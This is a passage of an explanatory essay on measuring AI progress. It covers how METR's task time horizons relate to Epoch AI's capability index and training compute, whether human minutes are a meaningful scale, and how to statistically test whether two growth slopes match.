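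A wide range of release dates also raises these numbers. METR's horizons cover models released from 2019 to late 2025, and Epoch AI notes that models so far apart in time will rank in much the same order on almost any benchmark. The formula could therefore have a high R² and still distinguish poorly between two models from the same year.

Translating one measure into another is also risky outside the range of the data. Ho and colleagues extend the capability trend to October 2028 and get a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours, so no one has observed whether the line stays straight for tasks anywhere near 17 weeks long.

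The link between two measures can instead be estimated from tasks. Fithian describes a general method that estimates each task's difficulty from the models' results, fits a curve from human time to difficulty, and then finds the human time at which a given model has an even chance of success. The fit does not use release dates. *BRIDGE* (2026) relates difficulty to human completion time in a similar way, and uses that relationship to predict how long people would need for a task from how models perform on it. The evidence then consists of many tasks of varied length, instead of a short list of models that are nearly in order of release.

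### From compute to minutes by way of capability

The latent scale also offers a different estimate of elasticity. Ho and colleagues relate capability to training compute, F, by

C_m = κ · ln F + b

where b stands for the quality of the algorithms. To keep b fixed, they compared models within a family, which share the same algorithms and data and differ mainly in size. Three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models each, gave an average κ of 0.168. Substituting this relation into the horizon formula gives

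H ∝ F^(3.69 × 0.168) = F^0.62

Ten times the compute then goes with a horizon about 4.2 times as long. The elasticity ranges from 0.44 to 0.74 depending on the family. The calculation assumes that the horizon formula also holds for the LLaMA models.

Ho and colleagues also estimated κ from all models with known compute and got 0.22, which implies an elasticity of 0.81. That is almost the same as the 0.80 from dividing the slopes since 2019. The two figures are close because later models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so the apparent effect of compute in a comparison across years includes the effect of better algorithms. Ho and colleagues expected this bias, so they preferred the estimate from within model families. Comparing models within a family removes most of the effect of release date, but the result is still not a causal elasticity.

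### A translation that returns its own input

Epoch AI estimates that the leading ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At 5 points per doubling, that equals

14 / 5 = 2.8 doublings a year

or one doubling every 130 days. METR's doubling time since 2023 is 130.8 days. An index built from about 40 benchmarks and a suite of timed software tasks seem to have arrived independently at the same rate.

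To see why this proves little, suppose that the models behind the bridge gained E index points and n doublings of horizon over T years. The bridge is then E/n points per doubling, and the index rises by E/T points a year. Dividing one by the other gives

(E/T) / (E/n) = n/T

The index points cancel, leaving the number of doublings per year that METR measured in the first place. This is like converting an item's price from dollars to euros with an exchange rate calculated from that item's own two price tags. The savings account would pass the same test. With 5% interest a year and 1.86 doublings of horizon a year since 2019, each doubling corresponds to 2.7% interest, and dividing 5% by that figure gives 1.86 again.

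The cancellation is exact only if both steps use the same models and years. Here they differ, so the near-perfect match is partly luck. Epoch AI's figure of 14 points is based on data from September 2024 onward, while METR's doubling time of 130.8 days uses data from 2023 onward, and both measures have grown faster since 2024. METR's fit since 2024 gives a doubling time of 88.6 days, or 4.1 doublings a year, well above 2.8.

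The conversion is also out of date, because Epoch AI published it before METR enlarged its task suite. ECI rises by 24 points between GPT-4's November 2023 version and Claude Opus 4.5. On METR's older suite, the horizon grew 34-fold between those models, which is 5.1 doublings, or 4.7 ECI points per doubling. On the newer suite it grew 89-fold, which is 6.5 doublings, or 3.7 points per doubling. Dividing 14 points a year by 3.7 points per doubling gives 3.8 doublings a year, close to METR's 4.1 since 2024. The two measures agree again once the periods and suites roughly match, but at a different rate, and the agreement is as circular as before.

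The match still suggests that ECI and the logarithm of the horizon had a roughly linear relation over these models, because a single number of points per doubling would not have worked if the two had followed differently shaped paths. Epoch AI's trend also includes models released after METR's January 2026 fit. For those models, dividing by the number of points per doubling gives a forecast of their horizons, which measurements could prove wrong.

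### Testing a bridge on later models

A translation becomes informative when someone fits the formula to one set of models and then uses it, unchanged, to predict the horizons of models released later. Ho and colleagues used a random split, which is a weaker test because most of the held-out models were released shortly before or after models used in the fit, so the formula mainly had to fill gaps. Fitting it to models released before 2025 and predicting the horizons of those released from 2025 onward would show whether it can forecast.

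Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, allows a rough check of the 5-point rule from ECI's launch. Its ECI is 155.0, compared with 150.0 for Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 320 minutes. The rule therefore predicts one doubling, to 10.7 hours, and METR's estimate was about 12. But GPT-5 also has an ECI of 150, and its horizon is only about three and a half hours on the newer suite, so the same rule predicts seven hours if GPT-5 is the starting point. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is wide enough to include both predictions, as well as no growth since Opus 4.5.

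*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses a cleaner method. It fitted scores read off Anthropic's chart to the logarithms of METR's horizons, with an R² above 0.99, and published predictions for two models before METR had reported on them. The predicted horizons were 18.8 hours at 50% success and 2.6 hours at 80% for Claude Opus 4.7, and 40.3 and 5.5 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The post acknowledges that both 50% predictions were too long for METR's suite to test properly. The 80% predictions fell within the suite's range, so they are the better test of the conversion.

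A rule for translating another measure into task horizon is also useful only if it predicts better than release date alone. Horizons have grown so steadily that a new frontier model's release date is enough to forecast its horizon. The two methods give different predictions for models released at about the same time with different scores. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out six days after Claude Opus 4.6 and has an ECI of 146.2, nearly nine points lower. The 5-point rule predicts that GLM-5 has a horizon of about three and a half hours, about 3.4 times shorter than that of Opus 4.6, while the release date predicts almost no difference. Pairs of models released in the same month but trained with very different amounts of compute would test a power law in compute the same way.

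## Whether the ruler produces the exponential

Every conversion into minutes assumes that minutes are a sensible unit for what AI systems can do. METR's horizons form a straight line on a logarithmic axis. This may mean that AI ability is growing exponentially, or that ability is growing by equal steps and the exponential comes from using human minutes as the ruler. How to interpret the parallel between the horizon and compute lines depends on which explanation is right.

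### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

An ordinal scale gives only an order, such as runners' finishing places in a race, without the size of the gaps. On an interval scale, equal differences represent equal amounts, so the increase from 10°C to 20°C is the same as from 20°C to 30°C. But the zero is arbitrary, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so multiples are meaningful. Duration, temperature in kelvin, and counts of parameters and FLOP are all measured on ratio scales.

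A slope in orders of magnitude (OOM) per year is the logarithm of a yearly multiple, so it requires a ratio scale. ECI is at best an interval scale, so it has no such slope. Time horizon is a ratio scale of human working time, but not necessarily of ability.

Suppose four models come out a year apart, with horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 minutes, and three people each use a different formula to convert the horizon into ability.

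| Year | Ability = H | Ability = H² | Ability = log₂ H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 64 | 3 |
| Growth | 0.30 OOM per year | 0.60 OOM per year | 1 unit per year |

All three rank the models in the same order, but the second has twice the slope of the first, and the third shows no exponential. The ranking alone therefore doesn't determine the slope.

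Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that AI researchers are in this position. Measuring ability with a test score takes two steps, from the score to the trait that the test measures, and from that trait to whatever people care about. Rankings can hold even if both steps are only approximate. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to call her 50% better. Ratios hold only when both steps are nearly exact. A person who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, because speed is what we mean by "fast". Lewis finds no measure of AI for which both steps are that exact.

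### A steady score behind an exponential horizon

His case against time horizon starts from the raw score, the share of METR's tasks that a model completes. If we plot raw score against release date on an ordinary axis, the chart looks much like METR's logarithmic one, with a roughly straight line that gets steeper around 2024. Lewis finds that each doubling of the horizon goes with a gain of about 6 percentage points:

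H = H₀ · 2^(S/6)

where S is the score in points. One point is therefore worth about 12% more horizon. That is 7 seconds for a model with a one-minute horizon and nearly an hour and a half for a model with a 12-hour horizon. An OOM takes about 20 points, so METR's slope of 0.56 OOM per year since 2019 describes the same progress as a gain of 11 points a year.

The figure of 6 points can be derived from the task suite with almost no information about AI. METR's tasks run from about one second to 30 hours, a range of 16.7 doublings. If the tasks are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and a model completes every task shorter than its horizon and none longer, each doubling of the horizon adds 1/16.7 of the tasks, or 6.0 points. Real tasks are less evenly spaced and real models fail more gradually, so the close agreement is partly luck, but the spacing of the tasks clearly sets the conversion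 rate.

In a related calculation, the forum post *How to game the METR plot* works out which horizon would produce each model's overall accuracy, given the list of task lengths and a success curve of the same steepness for every model. The horizons still followed the exponential trend, even though the calculation ignored which tasks each model had passed. The author suspects that the trend follows "almost tautologically" from METR's choice of curve.

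The calculation works because models differ little in how quickly their success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) compared ways of fitting the curve by leaving out families of similar tasks and predicting the results on them. Using the same steepness for all models gave the best predictions. Once the steepness is fixed, a model's total score contains nearly all the information about its horizon.

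The post also warns that only 14 tasks took between one and four hours, the range that frontier models passed through in 2025. That is about seven tasks per doubling, so one extra success in this range would raise the horizon by roughly 10%. Many of the tasks are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems, which developers train their models on for commercial reasons. This is a good reason to distrust small differences between models, but it would affect the slope only if developers' training came to resemble METR's tasks more closely over time.

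### What the human times add

Kwa and colleagues timed people on the tasks, so the task lengths did not come from the models' results. The formula does not require models to fail more often on tasks that take people longer, and on some tasks they don't. METR (2026) cites OpenAI's results on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs. The price of a job should roughly reflect the hours it takes, but it did not correlate with a model's success rate, and METR's researcher could not explain why.

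On METR's own tasks, the average success rate across models falls by about 7 percentage points each time task length doubles. *How to game the METR plot* suggests that this pattern depends on the very short tasks. A reader who removed them found almost the same decline, 7.6 points per doubling instead of 7.2, although R² dropped from 0.83 to 0.51. Some drop is expected because length can explain less of the variation in success rates when the tasks differ less in length.

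A METR employee, replying to the post in a personal capacity, attributed the exponential to the tasks being spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of length and the models' raw scores rising at a roughly constant rate. METR chose the spread of task lengths but could only observe the rise in scores. If the models had stopped improving for a year, both the score and the horizon would have stayed flat.

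The raw score also depends more on METR's choice of tasks than the horizon does. On a suite with one task at each whole-minute length from 1 to 1,800 minutes, a model that completes every task up to its horizon and none beyond it would score 10% with a horizon of three hours, 20% with six and 40% with twelve. The score would then grow exponentially as the horizon did, while the horizon would be the same as on METR's suite. The steady rise of the raw score on METR's suite is therefore no more natural than the exponential rise of the horizon.

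Other success curves give an exponential too. The METR employee replaced the logistic curve with a crude straight line, another reader estimated success separately around each task length, and both found the same overall trend. METR later tried about a dozen methods on Claude Opus 4.6, the model whose estimate is most sensitive to the choice. Its 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. A factor of 1.5 is 0.18 OOM, which would change the slope of a seven-year line by only about 0.03 OOM per year even if all of it fell on the last point. These checks rule out the logistic curve as the source of the exponential, but they don't test whether minutes are the right unit, because every method expressed the horizon in minutes.

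Errors in the human times have little effect on the long-term slope because task lengths span a wide range, which METR puts at roughly a factor of 10,000, or 4 OOM. If METR overestimated the longest tasks by a factor of two relative to the shortest, the error would be 0.30 OOM out of 4, and the slope would be about 8% too steep. The same error matters more over a short period. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, both released in 2025, the horizon grew from about 60 to 293 minutes, or 0.69 OOM. If METR's times for five-hour tasks were twice too long relative to its times for one-hour tasks, the error would account for about 40% of that growth. Most of the longer tasks have no human timings, and METR reckons that a fifth of its researchers' estimates are wrong by more than a factor of four. The 2025 acceleration is therefore much less certain than the trend since 2019.

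Lewis accepts that the human times are real measurements. His answer is that the exponential may describe people. As a task gets harder for someone, he suggests, the time it takes grows exponentially:

time ∝ 10^(difficulty − ability)

An adult recalls a product from the times table in a second, where a child might need a minute, but few people would say the adult is 60 times better at maths. Psychologists find that completion times vary by multiples, both between people and between tasks. METR found that its own engineers were about ten times faster than hired professionals at tasks taken from METR's code. If Lewis is right, a model whose ability rises by equal steps will double its horizon at equal intervals, and the logarithm of the horizon is the better measure of ability.

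He adds that treating minutes as ability has odd consequences. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 has one of 719, so that upgrade would be a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. This point is weaker than it looks, because anything that doubles regularly, including the FLOP in a training run, gains more in its latest doubling than in its whole earlier history. The example shows only that equal numbers of minutes are not equal steps in what people intuitively call ability.

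Minutes are not a straightforward measure of usefulness either. METR warns that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, since a person may have to step in half as often but spend longer on each failure. One of METR's researchers, replying to *How to game the METR plot*, guessed that a doubling might speed up work on much longer tasks by a factor of only about 1.2. If so, the slope for speed of work would be about a quarter of the horizon's.

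### Deriving the horizon from the error rate

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, describe a simple mechanism that would make human time a natural unit after all. Suppose that a task consists of n steps, that each step fails with probability ε, and that the failures are independent. One failed step ruins the task. The probability of completing it is then

P = (1 − ε)ⁿ

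To find the 50% horizon, set P to 1/2 and take logarithms:

n = ln 2 / (−ln(1 − ε)) ≈ ln 2 / ε

The approximation works because −ln(1 − ε) is very close to ε when ε is small. With an error rate of 1% per step, the horizon is 0.693 / 0.01, or about 69 steps. With 0.5%, the approximation gives about 139 steps and the exact formula gives about 138. If a step takes a person one minute, these horizons are a little over one hour and a little over two hours.

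| Error per step | Success per step | 50% horizon | Success on a 69-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 69 steps | 50% |
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 138 steps | 71% |
| 0.25% | 99.75% | 277 steps | 84% |
| 0.125% | 99.875% | 554 steps | 92% |

Each row halves the error rate and doubles the horizon. The horizon's slope is therefore the error rate's slope with the sign reversed, so if the error rate halves every seven months, the horizon doubles every seven months. The success rate per step rises by less each time, first by half a percentage point, then a quarter, then an eighth.

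In this model a task takes people longer because it has more steps, whereas for Lewis it takes longer because it is harder. Both accounts produce an exponential horizon, so the trend doesn't favor either one. The way success rates fall as tasks get longer is better evidence. With a constant error rate ε, the 80% horizon is ln(1.25)/ε, which is 22 steps at an error rate of 1%, about a third of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so real success rates fall more gradually than a constant error rate implies.

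Toby Ord had earlier proposed a constant error rate as the simplest starting assumption, but in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* he now thinks that an AI agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. It therefore does worse than the constant-rate model predicts on tasks shorter than its 50% horizon and better on longer ones. The formula ln 2/ε is more useful for understanding why small changes in reliability can produce large changes in horizon than for calculating an actual model's error rate.

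### Bounded and unbounded measures

The success measures in the table above can't exceed 100%, but the horizon can grow indefinitely. Fogelson and colleagues show that this difference can reverse the conclusion about whether developers with small budgets will catch up with the frontier.

They compare a frontier developer, which triples its spending on training every year, with a developer on a fixed budget. They estimate that better hardware multiplies both developers' effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) by 1.36 a year, and that better algorithms multiply it by a further 2.8. The frontier developer's effective compute therefore grows 11.4-fold a year, and the other's grows 3.8-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the developer on a fixed budget follows the same path at about 55% of the speed.

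Fogelson and colleagues start both developers at GPT-4's release in March 2023 and let the frontier horizon double every seven months. Their formulas give these results:

| Years after GPT-4 | Frontier horizon | Fixed-budget horizon | Frontier success on one-hour tasks | Fixed-budget success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 64 minutes | 22 minutes | 51% | 29% |
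| 4 | 11.4 hours | 1.3 hours | 89% | 56% |
| 8 | 1,325 hours | 18 hours | 99.8% | 92% |

The frontier developer's lead in horizon grows from 42 minutes after two years to more than 1,300 hours after eight. Its lead over the same developer in success on one-hour tasks rises to 33 percentage points after four years and falls to 7 after eight. Fogelson and colleagues present their results as stylised estimates, not forecasts, and the distant horizons certainly shouldn't be read as predictions.

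The success rates must converge mathematically. If a measure has a ceiling and never falls as compute grows, both developers approach the same limit, so the gap between them eventually vanishes. Fogelson and colleagues call such measures "meek", because models on small budgets catch up, and call measures that preserve a gap "mighty".

If a measure has no ceiling and grows regularly enough, the gap between the frontier and a developer on a fixed budget closes only if the measure rises more slowly than log log C, where C is effective compute. If effective compute grows by a factor of b a year at the frontier and a for the fixed budget, the gap in log C after t years is t · (log b − log a), which keeps growing. The gap in log log C settles at log(log b / log a). A score that rises in proportion to log C, as Ho and colleagues assume for capability within a family of models, therefore leaves the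 developer on a fixed budget further behind each year.

Chess has both an unbounded measure, strength, and a bounded one, win rate. In the Bradley–Terry model, a player's probability of winning is their strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. A player ten times as strong as the opponent wins 91% of games, and one a hundred times as strong wins 99%. Further gains in strength hardly change the win rate. Even a cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so a supercomputer's extra strength barely raises its win rate against humans, though it still helps against other engines.

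The right measure depends on the use. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who work with AI agents. One checks the code every few hours and wants it to be correct each time, so this engineer has little to gain once a model is correct close to 100% of the time. The other wants to hand over the longest task a model can do at an acceptable failure rate, and benefits from every doubling of the horizon.

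### Comparisons that survive a change of ruler

Any ruler that gives better models higher numbers preserves their order, so rankings are the safest comparison. But rankings can still be wrong if the measurement gives a better model a lower number. METR edited Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which made its record strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's few failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and removing them made it steeper. Close rankings by horizon therefore need checking against the underlying results.

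Delays also don't depend on the scale used for ability, because they are measured in time. In the example from Fogelson and colleagues, the frontier developer reaches a horizon of 11.4 hours after four years, and the developer on a fixed budget reaches it after 7.3 years. The delay is 3.3 years whether we measure ability in minutes, logarithms or success rates. It also keeps growing on all three scales, even while the success rates converge.

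A sudden doubling of the pace is also a doubling on every smooth ruler. If a ruler turns ability A into f(A), the measured speed is f′(A) · dA/dt. A is practically the same just before and just after a sudden change, so f′(A) is too, and it cancels when we divide one speed by the other. Gradual acceleration does depend on the ruler, because a horizon that doubles every seven months accelerates when measured in minutes but grows steadily in logarithms. A sudden change can come from a kink in the ruler, and Lewis suspects METR's has one where its very short tasks give way to longer ones.

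Whether the slopes of two unlike measures match depends on how each measure is defined. Suppose METR had instead timed leading specialists, who take as long as its professionals on one-minute tasks but only 2.3 hours on tasks that take the professionals eight hours. If the two groups' times are related by a power law, a task time of t minutes becomes t^0.8 minutes, and every time-horizon slope shrinks by a fifth. The slope since 2023 would fall from 0.84 to 0.67 OOM per year, close to the 0.70 of frontier training compute, even though the models had passed exactly the same tasks.

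Matching slopes may therefore show only that training FLOP and task length, measured by how long a particular group of people takes, grow at the same rate. To conclude that ability itself grows as fast as compute, we would also need a reason to treat that group's minutes as proportional to ability.

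## Testing whether two slopes are the same

Even the narrower claim, that training FLOP and human minutes grow at the same rate, needs a statistical test, because every published slope is an estimate. Two slopes can look alike because they are close or because the estimates are too rough to show the difference. The standard test assumes the slopes are equal and rejects that assumption only if the data contradict it strongly, so it almost never does so when the data are poor. An equivalence test instead assumes that the slopes differ by more than a margin fixed in advance, and the analyst concludes that they match only if the data rule out a difference that large.

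### Choosing the models and the years

An analyst should settle which models and years to include before calculating any slope, since either choice can decide the result. Epoch AI, working with data up to May 2024, got these rates for training compute:

| Models | Period | Factor per year (90% interval) | OOM per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | since 2010 | 4.1 (3.7–4.6) | 0.61 |
| Notable models | since Feb 2022 | 4.4 (1.5–11.8) | 0.64 |
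| Ten largest at release | since 2010 | 5.3 (4.9–5.7) | 0.72 |
| Notable language models | since June 2017 | 9.5 (7.4–12.2) | 0.98 |
| Ten largest language models | since mid-2020 | 5.0 (3.1–7.3) | 0.70 |

METR's horizon slope since 2023, 0.84 OOM per year, is steeper than four of these and shallower than the one for all notable language models. Epoch AI suggests that training compute for language models grew so fast because they started well below the frontier and caught up with it around 2020. A series that is catching up is a poor comparison for the time horizon of frontier models, but someone who wanted to show compute growing faster could choose it and still describe it accurately.

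The row that starts in February 2022 shows how imprecise an estimate from a short window can be. Its central estimate is close to the long-run one, but the interval runs from 1.5-fold to almost 12-fold growth a year. Horizons have the same problem. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post, points out that METR's trend is clear over several years but hard to distinguish from noise over shorter periods. METR's intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Anthropic released Sonnet fifteen months later and the post's author considers it obviously more capable.

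Ideally, both series would include the same models. Developers disclose too little about compute for that, so the best an analyst can do is use the same years and the same kind of model.

### Fitting the lines

The next step is to take the base-10 logarithm of each value, y, and fit a straight line to it against the release date, t. Ordinary least squares, which minimises the squared vertical distances from the line, gives the slope

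s = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where t̄ and ȳ are averages. In January 2026 METR listed horizons on its new task suite for seven models beside their old ones, enough for a small example:

| Model | Release | Horizon (minutes) | log₁₀ | Distance from line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March version) | Mar 2023 | 3.5 | 0.54 | +0.22 |
| GPT-4 (November version) | Nov 2023 | 3.6 | 0.56 | −0.28 |
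| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 60 | 1.78 | −0.10 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 121 | 2.08 | +0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 101 | 2.00 | −0.06 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 214 | 2.33 | +0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 320 | 2.51 | +0.03 |

The line rises by 0.80 OOM per year, a doubling every 138 days. METR's own fit since 2023, which uses more models, gives 131.

The standard error of a slope, the typical size of its error, is the standard deviation of the distances from the line divided by √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)². Here that is 0.180 / 2.44 = 0.074. With so few points, the 95% interval extends 2.57 standard errors each way instead of the usual 1.96, so it runs from 0.61 to 0.99. These seven models are compatible with a yearly increase between fourfold and nearly tenfold.

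Because the denominator measures how spread out the dates are, lengthening the window reduces the standard error more than adding models does. Spreading the same number of models over twice as many years halves the standard error, while doubling the number of models within the same years cuts it by about a quarter. For the same reason, models at either end of the window affect the slope most. Removing the March version of GPT-4 raises the slope in this example from 0.80 to 0.97.

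### Errors that carry over from one model to the next

The formula for the standard error assumes that each model's distance from the line is unrelated to its neighbours'. This is unlikely to hold for AI models, because a new training method can lift several releases in a row and developers often build a model on its predecessor. Statisticians call this correlation between neighbours autocorrelation. When it is positive, twelve models provide less information than twelve independent ones would, and the formula underestimates the standard error.

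If neighbouring distances have a correlation of ρ that fades steadily as models get further apart, the standard error in a long, regular series grows by a factor of

√((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ))

A correlation of 0.3 makes the error 1.4 times as large, and a correlation of 0.5 makes it 1.7 times as large.

Since nobody knows ρ in advance, econometricians estimate the effect from the data. They replace the ordinary variance of the distances with a long-run variance:

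σ² = γ₀ + 2 · Σ k(j/M) · γⱼ

Here γ₀ is the ordinary variance and γⱼ is the covariance between distances j steps apart. The weights k usually shrink as j grows, and the bandwidth M controls how quickly. *Powerful Trend Function Tests That are Robust to Strong Serial Correlation* (2003) explains that tests with this correction still reject far too often when the autocorrelation is strong. Bunzel and Vogelsang, who wrote the paper, use critical values that depend on M as a share of the series length. They also shrink the test statistic when the distances behave like a random walk, drifting away from the line instead of returning to it.

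For distances that do return to the line, they recommend a bandwidth of 2% of the series. With twelve models, that is about a quarter of one model, so the correction would have almost no data to use. In the seven-model example, the estimated correlation between neighbouring distances is −0.33, but its standard error is about 0.38 because there are so few models, so the true value could easily be positive.

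Better formulas may not solve this. *Further Results on Size and Power of Heteroskedasticity and Autocorrelation Robust Tests* (2017) shows that a large class of corrected tests performs poorly when testing hypotheses about trends. It also cites a 1995 study in which confidence intervals using several such corrections missed the true value much too often. With a dozen models, it is more honest to assume a few plausible values of ρ, such as 0, 0.3 and 0.5, and report the interval for each.

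### A test for a common slope

To compare two slopes, the analyst subtracts one from the other and works out the standard error of the difference. If the errors in the two series are independent, this is

SE = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

If the same event pushes both series above their lines, part of the error cancels in the subtraction, so the true uncertainty in the difference is smaller. When every model has both a horizon H and a compute estimate C, it is simpler to fit one line to log(H/C) against the date. Its slope is the difference between the two slopes, and any shared errors cancel.

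Vogelsang and Franses (2005), in *Testing for Common Deterministic Trend Slopes*, developed a formal version for several series at once. The framework gives each series i its own level, slope and error:

yᵢₜ = μᵢ + βᵢ · t + uᵢₜ

The hypothesis of a common slope is β₁ = β₂, and so on for any further series. The test measures how far apart the fitted slopes are, relative to an error that allows for correlation within and between the series. Vogelsang and Franses used it to test whether the national incomes of seven European countries were converging. Their 2001 working paper used Dutch temperatures since 1706, treating each month of the year as a separate series. January and March had the same upward trend, September cooled, and the other months had no trend.

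AI data fit this method poorly in several ways. It assumes that every series is observed at regular intervals and on the same dates. In the table of seven models, one pair of neighbours is fifteen months apart and another is about five weeks apart, so a correlation "one step apart" doesn't refer to a fixed length of time. The critical values come from theory for long series. The Dutch series spans almost three centuries, whereas METR re-estimated 14 models on its new suite, and only 11 of them were state of the art at release. The method also assumes that the errors are stationary, so that a series that departs from its trend line tends to return to it. Improvements in AI may persist instead, because later developers keep what worked.

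Keeping only frontier models also makes the choice of later models depend partly on the errors of earlier ones. An unusually strong model raises the level that later releases must beat, so the series excludes weaker ones that would have fallen below the line.

A related test compares ratios of slopes, such as the ratio of horizon slope to compute slope, which is the elasticity from the earlier power law. Vogelsang (2026) developed the test in *Testing Hypotheses About Ratios of Linear Trend Slopes in Systems of Equations* for climate research, where scientists divide the warming trend higher in the atmosphere by the trend at the surface and compare models with observations. Regressing one series on the other gives a biased ratio because noise in the second series also enters the regression error. Dividing one fitted trend slope by the other avoids this bias. Regressing log horizon on log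 compute has the same problem, and it underestimates the elasticity if the errors in the two measures are unrelated.

### Compute against time horizon since 2023

The published rates allow a rough test without the underlying data. Epoch AI's 90% interval for growth in frontier training compute is 4 to 6 times a year, and METR's interval for the horizon's doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days. METR's January table does not give the level of its interval. The calculation below assumes 95%, because *AI Doubling Rate*, an interactive version of METR's original chart, describes the band around the trend as a 95% interval.

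Dividing the width of each interval by twice the appropriate multiplier gives its standard error in OOM per year:

compute: slope 0.70, SE = (0.778 − 0.602) / (2 × 1.645) = 0.054

horizon: slope 0.84, SE = (1.028 − 0.683) / (2 × 1.96) = 0.088

The difference is 0.14, and its standard error is √(0.054² + 0.088²) = 0.103. The 95% interval for the difference is therefore

0.14 ± 1.96 × 0.103, or −0.06 to 0.34

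The interval includes zero, so the standard test does not reject equal slopes. But the upper end, a difference of 0.34 OOM per year, is equally compatible with the data, and there the horizon's yearly growth factor is 2.2 times that of compute. If compute grows fivefold in a year, the horizon could grow elevenfold.

An equivalence test needs a margin, the largest difference in slope that is too small to matter, which should depend on how the comparison will be used. A margin of 0.1 OOM per year, for example, allows the yearly growth factors to differ by up to 26%, and the two lines could be about a factor of three apart after five years. The usual procedure runs a one-sided test against each end of the margin. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between −0.1 and 0.1. Here the interval runs from −0.03 to 0.31, so the test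 does not establish that the slopes are equivalent. It would do so only with a margin of at least 0.31, and two quantities would then count as growing equally fast even if one gained a factor of two on the other every year.

The standard errors are too large for the equivalence test to have succeeded, whatever the slopes were. If both estimates had been exactly 0.70, the 90% interval would still have run from −0.17 to 0.17, which is wider than the margin. To pass at a margin of 0.1, even with identical estimates, METR would need to cut its standard error to about a third of its current size, which corresponds to an interval of roughly 123 to 140 days for its doubling time.

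The real uncertainty is probably larger, because METR's interval leaves out the chance that other models would have given a different trend. If both standard errors had to be multiplied by 1.7, as they would with a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval for the difference would widen to [−0.21, 0.49]. The calculation also departs from the proper procedure by comparing the compute rate since 2020 with the horizon rate since 2023.

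### Moving the starting date

METR's fits since 2019 and 2024 show how much the window matters. The interval for 2019 comes from METR's older task suite.

| Horizon fit | Horizon slope | Horizon minus compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 0.56 | −0.14 | −0.28 to 0.00 |
| since 2023 | 0.84 | +0.14 | −0.06 to 0.34 |
| since 2024 | 1.24 | +0.54 | none published |

Whether the horizon has grown faster or slower than compute depends on the starting date. It has grown more slowly since 2019 and faster since 2023, by nearly the same amount, though one end of the 2019 interval for the difference is almost exactly zero. For the 2024 fit, a standard test would reject equal slopes unless METR's standard error were at least about 0.27, three times that of the 2023 fit. Someone could use these figures to argue that compute grows faster, that the horizon grows faster, or that the data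 show no clear difference. They could probably also get a nearly perfect match by choosing a starting date between 2019 and 2023 that puts the horizon slope close to 0.70.

An early estimate of compute growth, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. That is 1.06 OOM, or more than tenfold, per year. Over the whole period, compute had grown by a factor of more than 300,000. The series included well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and had enough public information to estimate it. OpenAI warned that past trends couldn't show how long the growth would last, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident it would stop soon.

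Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, while OpenAI's trend implied about ten doublings. Ten doublings are a factor of 1,024, so extrapolating the trend over those three years would have overestimated the largest run's compute more than 500-fold.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, measured growth in training compute using 123 systems, compared with OpenAI's 15. They found that compute doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2022, and about every ten months in a separate group of very large models that began with AlphaGo in late 2015. These slopes are roughly 0.6 and 0.4 OOM per year, far below OpenAI's 1.06.

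The larger dataset gives a doubling time of 3.7 months over nearly the same years as OpenAI's 2018 analysis, so OpenAI had not simply miscalculated. A single trend may have slowed down. Sevilla and colleagues prefer another explanation, though they are not confident about the division it relies on. They suggest that a few companies with large budgets started a new trend far above the old one, and that a line through both groups joined the bottom of one to the top of the other. Under either explanation, AlphaGo Zero was near the end of OpenAI's series, where a high point tilts a line most. Four years later, it was in the middle of the large-model series and no longer steepened the trend.

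### When one slope does not describe the series

Every test so far assumes that each series has a single slope. If a trend bends, the fitted slope is an average over the window. Suppose that compute grows steadily at 0.70 OOM per year for six years while the horizon's slope rises evenly from 0.4 to 1.0. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced horizon data would also have a slope of 0.70, so the test would show a perfect match even though the two growth rates were equal only at one point, three years in.

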